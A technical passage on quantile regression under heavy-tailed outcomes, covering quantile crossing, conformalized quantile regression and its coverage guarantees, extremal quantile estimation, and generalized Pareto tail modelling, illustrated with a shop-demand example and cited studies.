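Koenker shows that fitted quantiles can cross in time series too. He fitted the quantiles of the three-month US Treasury bill rate, from 1971 to 2015, as linear functions of the previous month's rate and recent changes. The least squares slope on the previous rate was 0.99, but the slopes in the quantile fits were above 1 for levels over 0.5 and below 1 for lower levels. The fitted quantiles therefore spread apart as the rate rises and must cross at some low rate. Koenker regards such a model as at best a local approximation.

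The simplest fix for crossed quantiles is rearrangement, which sorts the fitted quantiles for each forecast into increasing order. Suppose the fitted 80% quantile is 2.3 and the fitted 90% quantile is 2.1. For a fitted quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the pinball loss equals τ(y-q) plus the amount, if any, by which q exceeds y. Swapping the two values leaves the sum of those excess amounts unchanged and lowers the sum of the τ(y-q) terms by (0.9 - 0.8) × (2.3 - 2.1) = 0.02, whatever the outcome. So if all levels have equal weight, sorting crossed quantiles always lowers the total loss.

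Rearranging crossed quantiles often brings only a small gain. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, fitted neural networks to the 5% and 95% quantiles on 11 data sets and found that the two rarely crossed, as expected for levels so far apart. Rearrangement shortened the average interval from 1.49 to 1.41, in units of the average absolute outcome, and left coverage about the same. Quantile forests don't need rearrangement because they compute all quantiles from one weighted distribution.

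The other fix prevents crossing. The network of Meyer and colleagues predicts the lowest of its five levels directly and obtains each higher level by adding log(1 + e^r) to the one below, where r is an unrestricted output of the network. This increment is always positive, so the forecasts stay in order. Neither fix guarantees accuracy, since five quantiles in the right order can all be too low.

### Conformalized quantile regression

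The fitted 5% and 95% quantiles make a 90% interval, but it is not guaranteed to cover 90% of new outcomes. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training data, which makes the intervals too narrow, and a smoother one can make them too wide. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, nominal 90% intervals covered 88.5% of new outcomes when built from neural networks and 92.6% when built from quantile forests. They also cite a study in which the coverage of neural networks' 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the tuning.

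Romano and colleagues correct the interval with data that the model has not seen. For a nominal coverage of 1-δ, their method, conformalized quantile regression, has five steps:

1. Split the past days at random into a fitting set and a calibration set of n days.
2. Fit the δ/2 and 1-δ/2 quantiles on the fitting set, by any method.
3. Give each calibration day a score, the larger of "lower end minus outcome" and "outcome minus upper end". A positive score is the distance by which the interval missed. A negative score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, with a minus sign.
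4. Find Q, the r-th smallest score, where r is (1-δ)(n+1) rounded up.
5. For a new day, subtract Q from the fitted lower end and add Q to the upper end.

With 19 calibration days and δ = 0.1, r is 18, so Q is the second-largest score. If the fitted interval runs from 110 to 250 units, a demand of 300 gives a score of 50 and a demand of 200 gives a score of -50. If Q is 30, every interval widens by 30 units at each end. A negative Q narrows them.

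The guarantee requires the calibration days and the new day to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new day's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when that score is at most Q, which happens when its rank is r or lower. This has probability r/(n+1), which is at least 1-δ and, if no scores are tied, at most 1-δ + 1/(n+1). The argument does not depend on the distribution of the outcome or the quality of the fitted quantiles, so it holds for heavy tails. However, trends and seasons break exchangeability, so the guarantee does not automatically hold for time series. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that weighted versions of the method can account for data that drift.

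Romano and colleagues compared their method with two older conformal methods, which start from a forecast of the mean. The standard version adds the same margin to every forecast. The locally adaptive version scales the margin by an estimate of how far outcomes typically fall from the forecast. The table gives averages over 11 data sets and 20 random splits of each, for a target coverage of 90%.

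| Method | Width, forests | Coverage, forests | Width, neural networks | Coverage, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.6% | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Standard conformal | 2.24 | 90.0% | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Locally adaptive conformal | 1.82 | 90.0% | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.3% | 1.40 | 90.1% |

The corrected intervals were shorter than the uncorrected ones, even though their models were fitted on less data. Romano and colleagues give two possible reasons. The correction can narrow intervals that are too wide. Because it also protects coverage, they could tune the quantile levels by cross-validation, which chose levels that gave narrower intervals than the nominal levels did.

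### One correction for two unequal tails

Moving both ends of the interval outward by the same Q can leave nearly all the misses on one side, especially when the outcome has one heavy tail. Suppose the fitted interval for the Pareto demand has the correct lower end, 1.017, but its upper end is the 90% quantile, 2.154, instead of the 95% quantile. Demand falls below the interval 5% of the time and above it 10% of the time, so coverage is 85%. With plenty of calibration data, Q is only 0.017. This moves the lower end almost to 1, the smallest possible demand, and the added coverage there brings the total to 90%. The upper end is now 2.171, and demand still exceeds it 9.8% of the time.

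Romano and colleagues also give a version that corrects each end separately, with its own scores and its own miss rate of δ/2. In the Pareto example this would raise the upper end to 2.71. This version guarantees that neither side's miss rate exceeds δ/2 on average, which is close to what Allen and colleagues require of a central interval. In the experiments, correcting the ends separately increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests. A forecaster who cares about only one tail can use a one-sided bound, which is the fitted 1-δ quantile plus the r-th smallest value of "outcome minus fitted quantile".

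### Coverage on average and coverage on a given day

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over everything random, including which days fall into the calibration set. The true coverage for a particular calibration set may be higher or lower. Pasche and colleagues show that it follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 - l and l, where l is δ(n+1) rounded down. With 99 calibration days and a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a one-sided 99% bound with the same 99 days, l is 1, and the true coverage is below 97.0% for one calibration set in 20. In those cases, outcomes exceed the bound at least three times as often as intended.

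The guarantee also holds only on average over the predictors. The pooled 90% quantile ignores the shop's calendar but already has the right coverage overall. With enough calibration data, the conformal correction would be close to zero, so the shop would still run out far too often on market days.

Conditional coverage is a coverage guarantee that holds at every value of the predictors. If the predictors are continuous, any method that provides it without assumptions about the distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length, so no useful method can do this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

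The reason is that the data cannot rule out an abrupt change in a small region. For any value x of a continuous predictor and any outcome y, however absurd, we could alter the true distribution so that the outcome is always y when the predictor is within a tiny distance of x. If that distance is small enough, the past data almost certainly contain no day from the altered region, so they look the same as before. A method with guaranteed conditional coverage must include y in its interval there with probability at least 1-δ, and because the data look the same in both cases, it must also do so when the distribution is unaltered. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this result for every pair of x and y. An interval that includes each possible outcome with probability at least 1-δ has infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*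 (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference on the conditional mean and median.

The argument does not hold for predictors with only a few values. The shop can calibrate market days and ordinary days separately and get the guarantee for each, although each group then has only half the calibration data. For continuous predictors, a forecaster has to rely on the fitted quantiles. Pasche and colleagues point out that the corrected intervals come closer to conditional coverage when the original quantile regression is more accurate.

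The guarantee also covers only one outcome at a time. If seven daily 90% intervals held independently, all seven would hold in only 48% of weeks. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a conformal method that uses the largest deviation in the forecast period as the score, so that the corrected band contains the whole path with the stated probability. Each calibration example is then a whole week, so there are only a seventh as many examples if the weeks do not overlap.

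### Why rare misses need more calibration data

The correction Q is the r-th smallest of n scores, where r is (1-δ)(n+1) rounded up. If δ is below 1/(n+1), r is n + 1 and there is no such score, so by convention Q and the upper bound are infinite. A one-sided 90% bound therefore needs at least 9 calibration days, a 99% bound needs 99 and a 99.9% bound needs 999, which is nearly three years of daily data that the forecaster can't use to fit the quantiles. Correcting both ends of a central interval separately takes about twice as many days as a single bound with the same total miss rate. Pasche and colleagues add that even when δ is slightly above the limit, the variance of Q can be huge.

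No method can get round this with the same n days of data unless it makes an assumption about the tail. In the simple case without predictors, suppose the shop uses the largest of its n past demands as the bound. The new day is equally likely to have any rank, so its demand exceeds the bound with probability 1/(n+1). To make misses rarer, the shop could use ten times the old record instead. For a Pareto outcome with tail index α, a new record is more than ten times the old one with probability 10^(-α). The higher bound therefore makes misses a thousand times rarer if α = 3, but only about 21% rarer if α = 0.1.

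Whatever rule the shop uses to compute a finite bound from its n past demands, a heavy enough tail can bring the miss rate as close to 1/(n+1) as one likes. Guaranteeing a lower miss rate with a finite bound therefore requires some limit on how heavy the tail can be. Pasche and colleagues set this limit by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores and reading Q from the fitted tail.

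## What heavy-tailed errors do to the estimates

Quantile regression copes well with heavy-tailed errors when estimating the median and other central quantiles, because the fit depends on which side of the line an outcome lies and not on how far away it is. At extreme levels, few outcomes lie beyond the line, so the estimates become unreliable, and more so when the tail is heavier. The method also has no protection against extreme values of the predictors.

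### Outcomes far from the fitted line

A least-squares line is a weighted average of the lines through every pair of points, as Koenker explains in *Quantile Regression*. Each weight is proportional to the squared distance between the two predictor values. One extreme outcome changes every line through its point, which changes the average. Quantile regression selects one of the lines instead of averaging them, and an outcome off that line can move further from it without changing the fit. So the median line for the five days of demand and coach parties stayed the same when one demand rose tenfold.

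The same is true with any number of predictors. A small shift or tilt of the fitted plane changes the loss on each outcome off the plane by an amount that depends on the outcome's predictors and on whether it lies above or below the plane, but not on its distance from the plane. If an outcome above the plane moves further up, these changes stay the same, so there is still no small shift or tilt that improves the fit. Because the total loss is convex, the plane still minimizes it.

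This protection lasts only while such outcomes are few. Suppose the shop has 2,000 days of records and some contain absurdly large errors. It would take 1,001 bad records to make the sample median absurd, but only 21 for the 99% quantile and three for the 99.9% quantile.

When the large outcomes are genuine, ignoring distance also discards information needed to forecast extreme quantiles. A fit at level τ uses only the number of outcomes above the line and their predictor values, not the sizes of the largest demands, which show how heavy the tail is.

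### The median and the mean

In a large sample without predictors, the estimated τ-quantile is approximately normally distributed around the true quantile q, with variance τ(1-τ)/(n·f(q)²), where f(q) is the density of the outcome at q. The share of the n outcomes that fall below q has variance τ(1-τ)/n, and dividing by f(q)² converts this into the variance of the estimated quantile. Where outcomes are dense, a small change in q changes the share a lot, so the estimate is precise.

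The Cauchy distribution has a density of 1/π at its median, so the standard error of the sample median is π/(2√n). With 2,000 outcomes this is 0.035. The mean of 2,000 Cauchy outcomes has the same distribution as a single outcome, so it is more than 1 away from the centre half the time. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom has less extreme tails, but the variance of the sample mean is still 1.62 times that of the sample median. For normal outcomes, the sample median has 1.57 times the variance of the sample mean.

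Tian, Yim and Newton (2021), in *Tail-Heaviness, Asymmetry, and Profitability Forecasting by Quantile Regression*, compared median regression with least squares for forecasting US firms' profitability one year ahead. They made forecasts for each year from 1989 to 2018, using coefficients estimated from all firms over the previous ten years. Both methods used the previous year's profitability, with a separate slope for firms below the median, and a forecast of sales growth. The study used six measures of profitability, all with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

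Median regression had a lower mean absolute error on all six measures, by 0.06 to 0.42 percentage points, and every difference was significant at the 1% level. These gains are small relative to the standard deviation of profitability across firms, which is 16 to 26 points. They are also partly expected, because median regression minimises absolute error.

Least squares minimises squared error, so comparing squared errors is a harder test for median regression than comparing absolute errors. Tian and colleagues computed both for each measure within each industry and year. On average, the mean absolute error of least squares was 2.7% higher than that of median regression. The root mean squared error of median regression was 0.4% lower than that of least squares, so least squares did no better even on squared error.

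They also ran 512,000 simulated experiments with different degrees of skewness and tail heaviness. Median regression had a significantly lower absolute error in 34% of them on average, and least squares had a significantly lower squared error in 17.5%. Median regression's advantage grew as the tails became heavier.

Tian and colleagues excluded observations with profitability above 100% or below −100% and trimmed the top and bottom 1% of the data they used for estimation. They attribute the gain over least squares to better forecasts for the large majority of firms that are not extreme, so these results do not concern forecasts of extreme outcomes. Trimming probably helped least squares, so the gain might be larger on raw data.

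### How precision falls in the tail

In a power-law tail, P(Y > y) = c·y^(-α) with c constant, and the density is α·P(Y > y)/y. At the τ-quantile q, the density is therefore α(1-τ)/q. Putting this into the variance formula, taking the square root and dividing by q gives a relative standard error of √τ/(α√(n(1-τ))). At high levels √τ is close to 1, so the relative standard error is about 1/(α√k), where k = n(1-τ) is the expected number of outcomes above the quantile.

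The table applies this to 2,000 days (about five and a half years) of the Pareto demand. The last column shows a much heavier tail, with α = 1.

| Quantile level | k | True quantile (units) | Standard error (units) | Relative error, α = 3 | Relative error, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 215 | 5 | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 271 | 9 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 464 | 35 | 7.5% | 22% |
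| 0.999 | 2 | 1,000 | 236 | 24% | 71% |

The median estimated from the same data has a relative standard error of only 0.75%. The shop would need ten times as many days (55 years of records) to estimate the 99.9% quantile as precisely as the 99% quantile.

The small number of observations in the tail explains only part of the error. At the 99.9% level, the same formula gives a relative standard error of 24% for the Pareto outcome but 10% for an outcome with an exponential tail. In both cases, two observations are expected to exceed the quantile, but the largest outcomes are much further apart in the heavier tail, so one or two more or fewer exceedances than expected change the estimate more.

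### Three regimes and the failure of the normal approximation

The 24% in the table is only nominal, because the variance formula relies on the estimate being approximately normal. Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, worked out when this holds for linear quantile regression. The theory covers the lower tail, and the upper tail is its mirror image. It distinguishes three regimes by what happens to the quantile level as the sample grows:

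- In the central regime the level stays fixed, so k grows in proportion to n. The estimate is approximately normal.
- In the intermediate regime the level approaches 1, but slowly enough that k still grows without limit. The estimate is again approximately normal, with a variance that depends on the tail index.
- In the extreme regime the level approaches 1 so fast that k settles at a fixed number. The estimate does not become normal, however large the sample.

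A forecaster has one sample and one level, so the regimes serve as rival approximations, and the size of k decides which is accurate.

The difference is easy to explain without predictors. The probability that a new outcome exceeds the j-th largest of n past outcomes is approximately Γ_j/n, where Γ_j is the sum of j independent exponential variables with mean 1. For a pure power law, the j-th largest outcome is then (k/Γ_j)^γ times the true quantile, with γ = 1/α. If j and k are equal and large, Γ_j is nearly normal with mean k and standard deviation √k, so the ratio of the estimate to the true quantile is close to 1 with a standard deviation of about γ/√k, as in the formula above. If k is 2, Γ_j has too few terms to be nearly normal, and the estimate is skewed.

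At the 99.9% level with 2,000 days, any value between the second and third largest demands minimises the pinball loss, and the usual convention takes the third largest. The true quantile is 1,000 units, but this estimate is below 908 in half of samples and between 682 and 1,347 in 90% of them. The normal approximation gives a similar 90% range, 612 to 1,388, but does not capture the skew. The estimate is more than twice the true quantile in about 0.2% of samples, roughly 200 times as often as the normal approximation implies.

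With α = 1 the normal approximation is poor. Nine estimates in ten lie between 32% and 245% of the true quantile, but the approximation gives a range of -16% to 216%, which includes negative demand.

A heavier tail does not change how often new outcomes exceed the estimate. For any continuous distribution, a new outcome exceeds the third largest of 2,000 past outcomes with an average probability of 0.15% instead of 0.1%. In 90% of samples, the actual probability is between 0.04% and 0.31%. The same error in probability leads to a larger error in units when the tail is heavier.

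More data do not help if the forecaster uses them to estimate a more extreme quantile. With two million days and a level of 99.9999%, k is still 2. The relative error is the same as before, but the true quantile is 10,000 units, so the error in units is ten times as large. In *Reinforced Tail Quantile Regression*, Leng, He and colleagues (2026) describe the error of ordinary quantile regression as diverging in the extreme tail. They illustrate how few observations lie there with a sample from Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. Of its 58 observations above the 95% quantile, they count 47 as intermediate and only 11 as extreme.

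Simulations support the theory. Chernozhukov generated 3,000 samples of 500 outcomes each, with Cauchy errors and four predictors, and estimated the coefficients at the 2.5% level, where k, the quantile level times the sample size, is 12.5. The extreme-regime approximation nearly matched the simulated distribution of the estimates, but the normal approximation missed that distribution's asymmetry and thick tails.

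Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2017) compare the extreme-regime and normal approximations for samples of 200 Cauchy outcomes without predictors. With k defined as the sample size times the quantile level, the extreme-regime approximation was much closer at k = 5 and still clearly closer at k = 40. The two were about equally good at k = 60.

### Confidence intervals for extreme quantiles

The failure of the normal approximation also affects the stated uncertainty of a forecast. The ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the quantile on samples drawn with replacement from the data, does not solve this. It is inconsistent for extreme quantiles because no resample can contain an outcome larger than the largest one observed.

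Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a special form of subsampling, which draws many smaller samples from the data and estimates in each one a less extreme quantile with the same k. The full sample gives a good estimate of this quantile, so the subsample errors are easy to measure. A power-law tail has the same form at different scales, so these errors have about the same distribution, apart from scale, as the error in the extreme quantile estimate. Dividing each error by the gap between two fitted quantiles removes the unknown scale.

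They applied this to 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup stock from 2009 to 2015. The predictors were the previous day's rises and falls in Citigroup's price and in two Dow Jones indices, which makes seven coefficients with the constant. For the 0.5% quantile, k is 8.7, and a subsample of 91 days has the same k at a level of about 9.5%. The normal confidence intervals closely matched the subsampling intervals in the centre of the distribution but were often narrower below the 5% level, so a risk manager who relied on them would have been too confident about the worst days.

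The theory requires that extreme outcomes do not cluster. For example, Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that a market crash should not make another crash likely soon afterwards, and they treat whether this holds as an empirical question. Where extremes do cluster, ten exceedances may come from only two or three episodes, so the effective k is smaller than the number of exceedances.

### What each predictor costs

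A model with predictors has to estimate several coefficients from the exceedances. If the errors have the same distribution on every day, the average variance of the fitted quantile is d times the variance without predictors, where d is the number of coefficients including the constant. For errors with the Pareto tail and 2,000 days, the standard error at the 99% level rises from 7.5% of the error quantile without predictors to about 17% with five coefficients. Getting back to 7.5% would take five times as many days.

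Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore judge a regression by k/d, the expected number of exceedances per coefficient. If each predictor marks one of d equal groups of days, each coefficient is the sample quantile of its group, and each group has k/d expected exceedances. The normal approximation is adequate when k/d is above about 30, or above 15 to 20 if the predictors are continuous. When k/d is below 1, the estimates can be very inaccurate. In the Citigroup regression, k/d is 12 at the 5% level, where the two kinds of interval begin to differ, and 1.2 at the 0.5% level.

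Estimates for rare conditions are worse than k/d suggests. Suppose the shop adds a predictor that marks public holidays, which are 2% of days. Its 2,000 days of data include 40 holidays, and on average only 0.4 of them would have demand above the true 99% quantile. If this is the only predictor, the fitted 99% quantile for holidays is the largest of the 40 past holiday demands. Demand on a new holiday exceeds it with probability 1/41, or 2.4%, instead of 1%.

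Noise in the coefficients also produces a systematic error. Suppose a forecast of the 99% quantile of the Pareto outcome is equally likely to be 20% too low or 20% too high. Demand exceeds the low forecast 1.95% of the time and the high one 0.58% of the time, for an average of 1.27% instead of the intended 1%. The average is too high because the density falls as demand rises, so an underestimate adds more exceedances than an equal overestimate removes.

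*Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proves that quantile regression tends to cover too little even when the linear model is correct, and identifies error in the coefficients as the main source. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025) finds a visible bias with 300 observations and only 15 or 30 predictors. Overcoverage is possible but less common.

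### Flexible models at extreme levels

The proof of undercoverage is for linear models, but a simple case shows why more flexible models have the same problem. Suppose a regression tree sorts past days into groups of 100 similar days and forecasts the 99.9% quantile of each group, which is the largest demand in the group. A new demand exceeds it with probability 1/101, about ten times the intended rate, whatever the distribution of demand. The forecast is too low on average because a group of 100 days rarely contains a one-in-a-thousand day.

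Larger groups reduce this bias but mix different kinds of days. If the shop pools market days with ordinary days, it forecasts a 99.9% quantile of 1,651 units, when the correct values are 2,000 for market days and 1,000 for ordinary days. Demand then exceeds the forecast on 0.18% of market days and 0.02% of ordinary days. This error is smaller than the tree's error with groups of 100. The shop needs at least about 560 market days for separate forecasts to give a lower miss rate on market days than pooling does.

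Boosted trees and neural networks face the same trade-off. A model flexible enough to follow local differences also follows the few largest outcomes near each point. A stronger penalty on flexibility makes the estimate more stable, but it does so by relying more on data from less similar days. There is often enough data for a good compromise at the 90% level, but there may be no good compromise at the 99.9% level. Conformal calibration can correct the average coverage, but it needs at least 999 further days of data for a one-sided 99.9% bound.

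For this reason, some methods estimate the predictors' effects only at a less extreme level and extrapolate from there. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this because regression coefficients cannot be estimated reliably at levels as extreme as 1-1/n, where k is 1.

### Extreme predictor values

Quantile regression limits the influence of outlying outcomes, but not of outlying predictor values. Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, note that the pinball loss changes by at most the larger of τ and 1-τ for each unit of change in the forecast, which limits the effect of an outcome's size. But changing the slope by one unit changes the forecast by the value of the predictor, which has no limit.

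In the five-day example, suppose a clerk records 40 coach parties instead of 4 on the last day. The original median line was 1 + 0.75x, where x is the number of parties. At x = 40 it would forecast 31, when demand was 4, and this residual would outweigh all the others. The new median line, 1.89 + 0.05x, passes through the wrong record and shows almost no effect of coach parties. Raising one outcome tenfold, by contrast, left the median line unchanged.

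The same thing can happen when the records are correct. If 40 parties really came but demand was only 4, because most of them never entered the shop, a straight line is wrong at such extremes. The fitted line still tilts towards that day and gives poor forecasts for ordinary ones. If the relationship is linear over the whole range, an extreme predictor value helps, because it allows the slope to be estimated precisely. It is impossible to tell from the data near the centre which case applies.

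Flexible models are less likely to let one distant day distort the rest, but they tend to forecast poorly for such days. Leroux and colleagues split the expected loss into a part from typical predictor values and a part from values above a high threshold. The second part is weighted by the probability of exceeding the threshold, which shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Minimising the total loss therefore does little to make a model accurate there. Their alternative fits only the observations with the largest predictors and uses the proportions between the predictors, not their overall size. It assumes that the conditional quantile stops depending on overall size once the predictors are large enough.

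Chernozhukov's theory avoids the problem by requiring the predictors to lie in a bounded region, if necessary by discarding observations outside it, so the linear model applies only within that region. A shop that discards days with more than ten coach parties may get a reliable fitted line for ordinary days, but it has no forecast for a day with 40.

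## Modelling the tail separately with a generalized Pareto distribution

A common remedy for poor estimates at extreme levels is to use quantile regression only up to a threshold level τ0, such as 0.9 or 0.95, and fit a separate distribution to the outcomes above the predicted τ0 quantile. Fitting the 99.9% quantile directly to 2,000 days of data relies on about two exceedances and ignores their size. The usual training losses do not help, because the far tail barely affects them.

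Ordinary quantile regression also cannot extrapolate beyond the largest observation. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, drew 100 samples of 1,000 outcomes and averaged the quantile estimates. Sample quantiles became badly biased above the 99.9% level, where the expected number of exceedances per sample drops below one. A tail model fitted above the 90% quantile removed the bias.

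Another reason to model the tail separately is that a predictor may affect the tail and the centre differently. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes*, give the example of a weak economy, which can make an extreme financial loss more likely while hardly changing the median return.

### The distribution of excesses

An excess is the amount by which an outcome exceeds a threshold u. Under a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), an excess is larger than z with probability (1 + γz/σ)^(-1/γ), where σ is the scale and γ the shape. If γ = 0, the probability is exp(-z/σ). If γ is negative, no excess can be larger than -σ/γ.

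Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) showed that if the rescaled excesses converge to a continuous distribution as the threshold rises, that distribution must be a GPD, which makes the GPD a natural choice for the tail. Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem and note that most well-known distributions meet the convergence condition. Exceptions include distributions with tails that decay more slowly than any negative power of y, such as 1/log(y).

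For the Pareto outcome, the GPD is exact at every threshold. If Y exceeds u, it exceeds u + z with probability ((u+z)/u)^(-3) = (1 + z/u)^(-3), which is the tail probability of a GPD with γ = 1/3 and σ = u/3. At τ0 = 0.95 the threshold is 2.71, so σ = 0.905.

Inverting the GPD gives the quantile at any level τ above τ0:

q(τ) = q(τ0) + (σ/γ) × [((1-τ0)/(1-τ))^γ - 1]

The ratio (1-τ0)/(1-τ) is how many times more often the outcome exceeds the threshold than the target quantile. For a 95% threshold and a 99.9% target, the ratio is 50. Since 50^(1/3) is 3.684, the 99.9% quantile of the Pareto outcome is 2.71 + 2.71 × (3.684 - 1) = 10.0. If γ = 0, the formula becomes q(τ0) + σ × log((1-τ0)/(1-τ)).

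Weissman's 1978 version is simpler: q(τ) = q(τ0) × ((1-τ0)/(1-τ))^γ. It is the GPD formula with σ fixed at γ × q(τ0), so it suits only heavy tails and needs only the shape. For the Pareto outcome it also gives 2.71 × 3.684 = 10.0. Unlike the GPD, it depends on where zero lies. If a standing order added 500 units to every day's demand, the excesses and the GPD fit would stay the same, and the GPD forecast would rise from 1,000 units to the correct 1,500. Weissman's formula with the same shape would give 2,842.

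### From excesses to a forecast

The full method has five steps:

1. Fit the conditional τ0-quantile by ordinary quantile regression. This gives each day its own threshold u(x), where x stands for the day's predictors.
2. Compare each past outcome with its own day's threshold and keep the excesses of the days that lie above it, about n(1-τ0) of them.
3. Fit the scale and the shape by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the sum, over all excesses z, of log σ + (1 + 1/γ) × log(1 + γz/σ), which statisticians call the deviance. Both parameters may depend on the predictors.
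4. For a new day, put its threshold, scale and shape into the quantile formula to forecast any level above τ0.
5. Use the ordinary quantile forecasts for levels up to τ0.

The formula returns the threshold at τ = τ0, so the two parts meet without a gap. It always rises with τ, so quantiles above τ0 cannot cross. The ordinary quantiles below τ0 can still cross each other or the threshold, and sorting them fixes that.

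Suppose half of the shop's 2,000 days are market days. At τ0 = 0.95, the thresholds are 271 units on ordinary days and 543 on market days, with about 50 excesses in each group. The scales are 90 and 181 units, and the shape is 1/3 for both. The formula gives 99.9% quantiles of 1,000 units for ordinary days and 2,000 for market days, compared with 1,651 for both when the days were pooled. Fitting the 99.9% quantile directly in each group would rely on one expected exceedance. The tail model can use all 100 or so excesses to estimate the common shape, while still giving each group its own threshold and scale.

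The threshold has to vary with the predictors for this to work well. Demand exceeds a fixed threshold of 300 units on 3.7% of ordinary days and 30% of market days, so most excesses would come from market days, including many that are not unusual for a market day.

Pasche and Engelke add that the threshold for a past day should come from a model that was not trained on that day's outcome. A flexible model fits the large outcomes in its training data too closely, so the excesses over its threshold are too few and too small. They either use quantile forests, where each day's threshold can come from the trees grown without that day, or fit the threshold model several times, each time leaving out the part of the data it will predict.

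The fitted tail also gives the probability of exceeding any value y above the threshold u, which is (1-τ0) × (1 + γ(y-u)/σ)^(-1/γ). Pasche and Engelke used such a tail model, fitted to the years 1930 to 1958, to forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern. The long-run probability that the flow exceeds its 100-year level on a given day is 1 in 36,500. On 21 August 2005, the day before a severe flood first passed that level, the model gave a probability of about 2.5% for the next day, 920 times the long-run value.

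### How much depends on the shape

The table shows the formulas applied to the Pareto outcome from τ0 = 0.95, with the correct threshold and scale but different shape values.

| Assumed shape | GPD, 99% quantile | GPD, 99.9% quantile | GPD, 99.99% quantile | Weissman, 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| 1/3 (true) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 21.5 | 10.0 |
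| 0.5 | 5.0 | 13.7 | 41.4 | 19.2 |

The largest GPD forecast is only 19% above the smallest at the 99% level, but five times as large at the 99.99% level. At the 99.9% level, outcomes should exceed the forecast once in a thousand times, but they exceed the forecast of 6.3 about four times in a thousand and the forecast of 13.7 about 0.4 times. Weissman's formula is more sensitive to a wrong shape parameter because the error also makes its scale wrong.

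A fitted scale partly compensates for a wrong shape. If a forecaster assumes an exponential tail, maximum likelihood sets σ to the average excess, 1.36, and the 99.9% forecast is 8.0 instead of 6.3. This helps less further into the tail, where outcomes exceed the 99.99% forecast of 11.2 seven times as often as intended.

The shape estimate from a GPD fit is imprecise. Its standard error is about (1+γ)/√k, where γ is the true shape and k is the number of outcomes above the threshold u. With 100 exceedances and a true shape of 1/3, the standard error is 0.13, so estimates of 0.2 and 0.45 would both be unsurprising. Forecasters who use Weissman's formula often estimate the shape with the Hill estimator, the average of log(y/u) over the outcomes y above u. For a pure power law its standard error is γ/√k, or 0.033 here, which is smaller because there is no separate scale to estimate.

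For the Pareto outcome and 2,000 days, the relative standard error of the 99.9% quantile is about 24% for the direct estimate, 19% for the GPD and 13% for Weissman's formula with the Hill estimator. At the 99.99% level, the expected number of exceedances is only 0.2, so there is no useful direct estimate, and the relative standard error is 41% for the GPD and 21% for Weissman's formula. Weissman's simpler formula has the smaller error here because the Pareto outcome is a pure power law.

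### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold leaves more excesses, which reduces sampling error, but the GPD or power law may be a poorer approximation closer to the centre of the distribution. The theory requires the number of excesses k to grow with the sample size n while k/n shrinks to zero, but this condition does not determine which k to use for a given sample.

Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom shows the trade-off, because its tail approaches a power law slowly. The estimates in the table use the Hill estimator and Weissman's formula with 2,000 outcomes. The true shape parameter is 1/3 and the true 99.9% quantile is 10.2.

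| Threshold level τ0 | Exceedances k | Typical estimated shape | Typical 99.9% forecast | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.47 | 14.2 | +39% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.41 | 11.6 | +14% | 15% |
| 0.98 | 40 | 0.37 | 10.5 | +3% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.36 | 10.3 | +1% | 19% |

The 98% threshold is the best of these four, but its total error is not far below the 24% of a direct estimate. The 90% threshold is worse than using no tail model.

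Pasche and Engelke point out that cross-validation does not show which threshold to choose, because each threshold produces a different set of excesses and the deviances are therefore not comparable. They recommend stability plots. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with shape γ and scale σ, the excesses over a higher threshold u + v follow a GPD with the same shape and a scale of σ + γv. A forecaster can therefore plot the estimated shape against the threshold and choose a point above which it is roughly constant. Noise often makes this point hard to identify. In the table, the estimated shape falls from 0.47 to 0.41 between the first two thresholds, while each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04.

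The choice of τ0 does not always matter much. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022), in *Extremal Random Forests*, set τ0 to 0.8 in their simulations and found that other levels gave similar results. They drew outcomes from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and fitted a GPD with a free scale, whereas Weissman's formula keeps the scale in fixed proportion to the threshold.

### Why the shape is often constant

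Forecasters often let the scale vary with the predictors but use one shape for all cases. If the shop divided its 100 excesses among ten kinds of day, each shape estimate would have a standard error of about 0.42. Some estimates would be negative, implying a maximum possible demand, and others would be near 0.8. These differences would be almost entirely noise, which the quantile formula would magnify.

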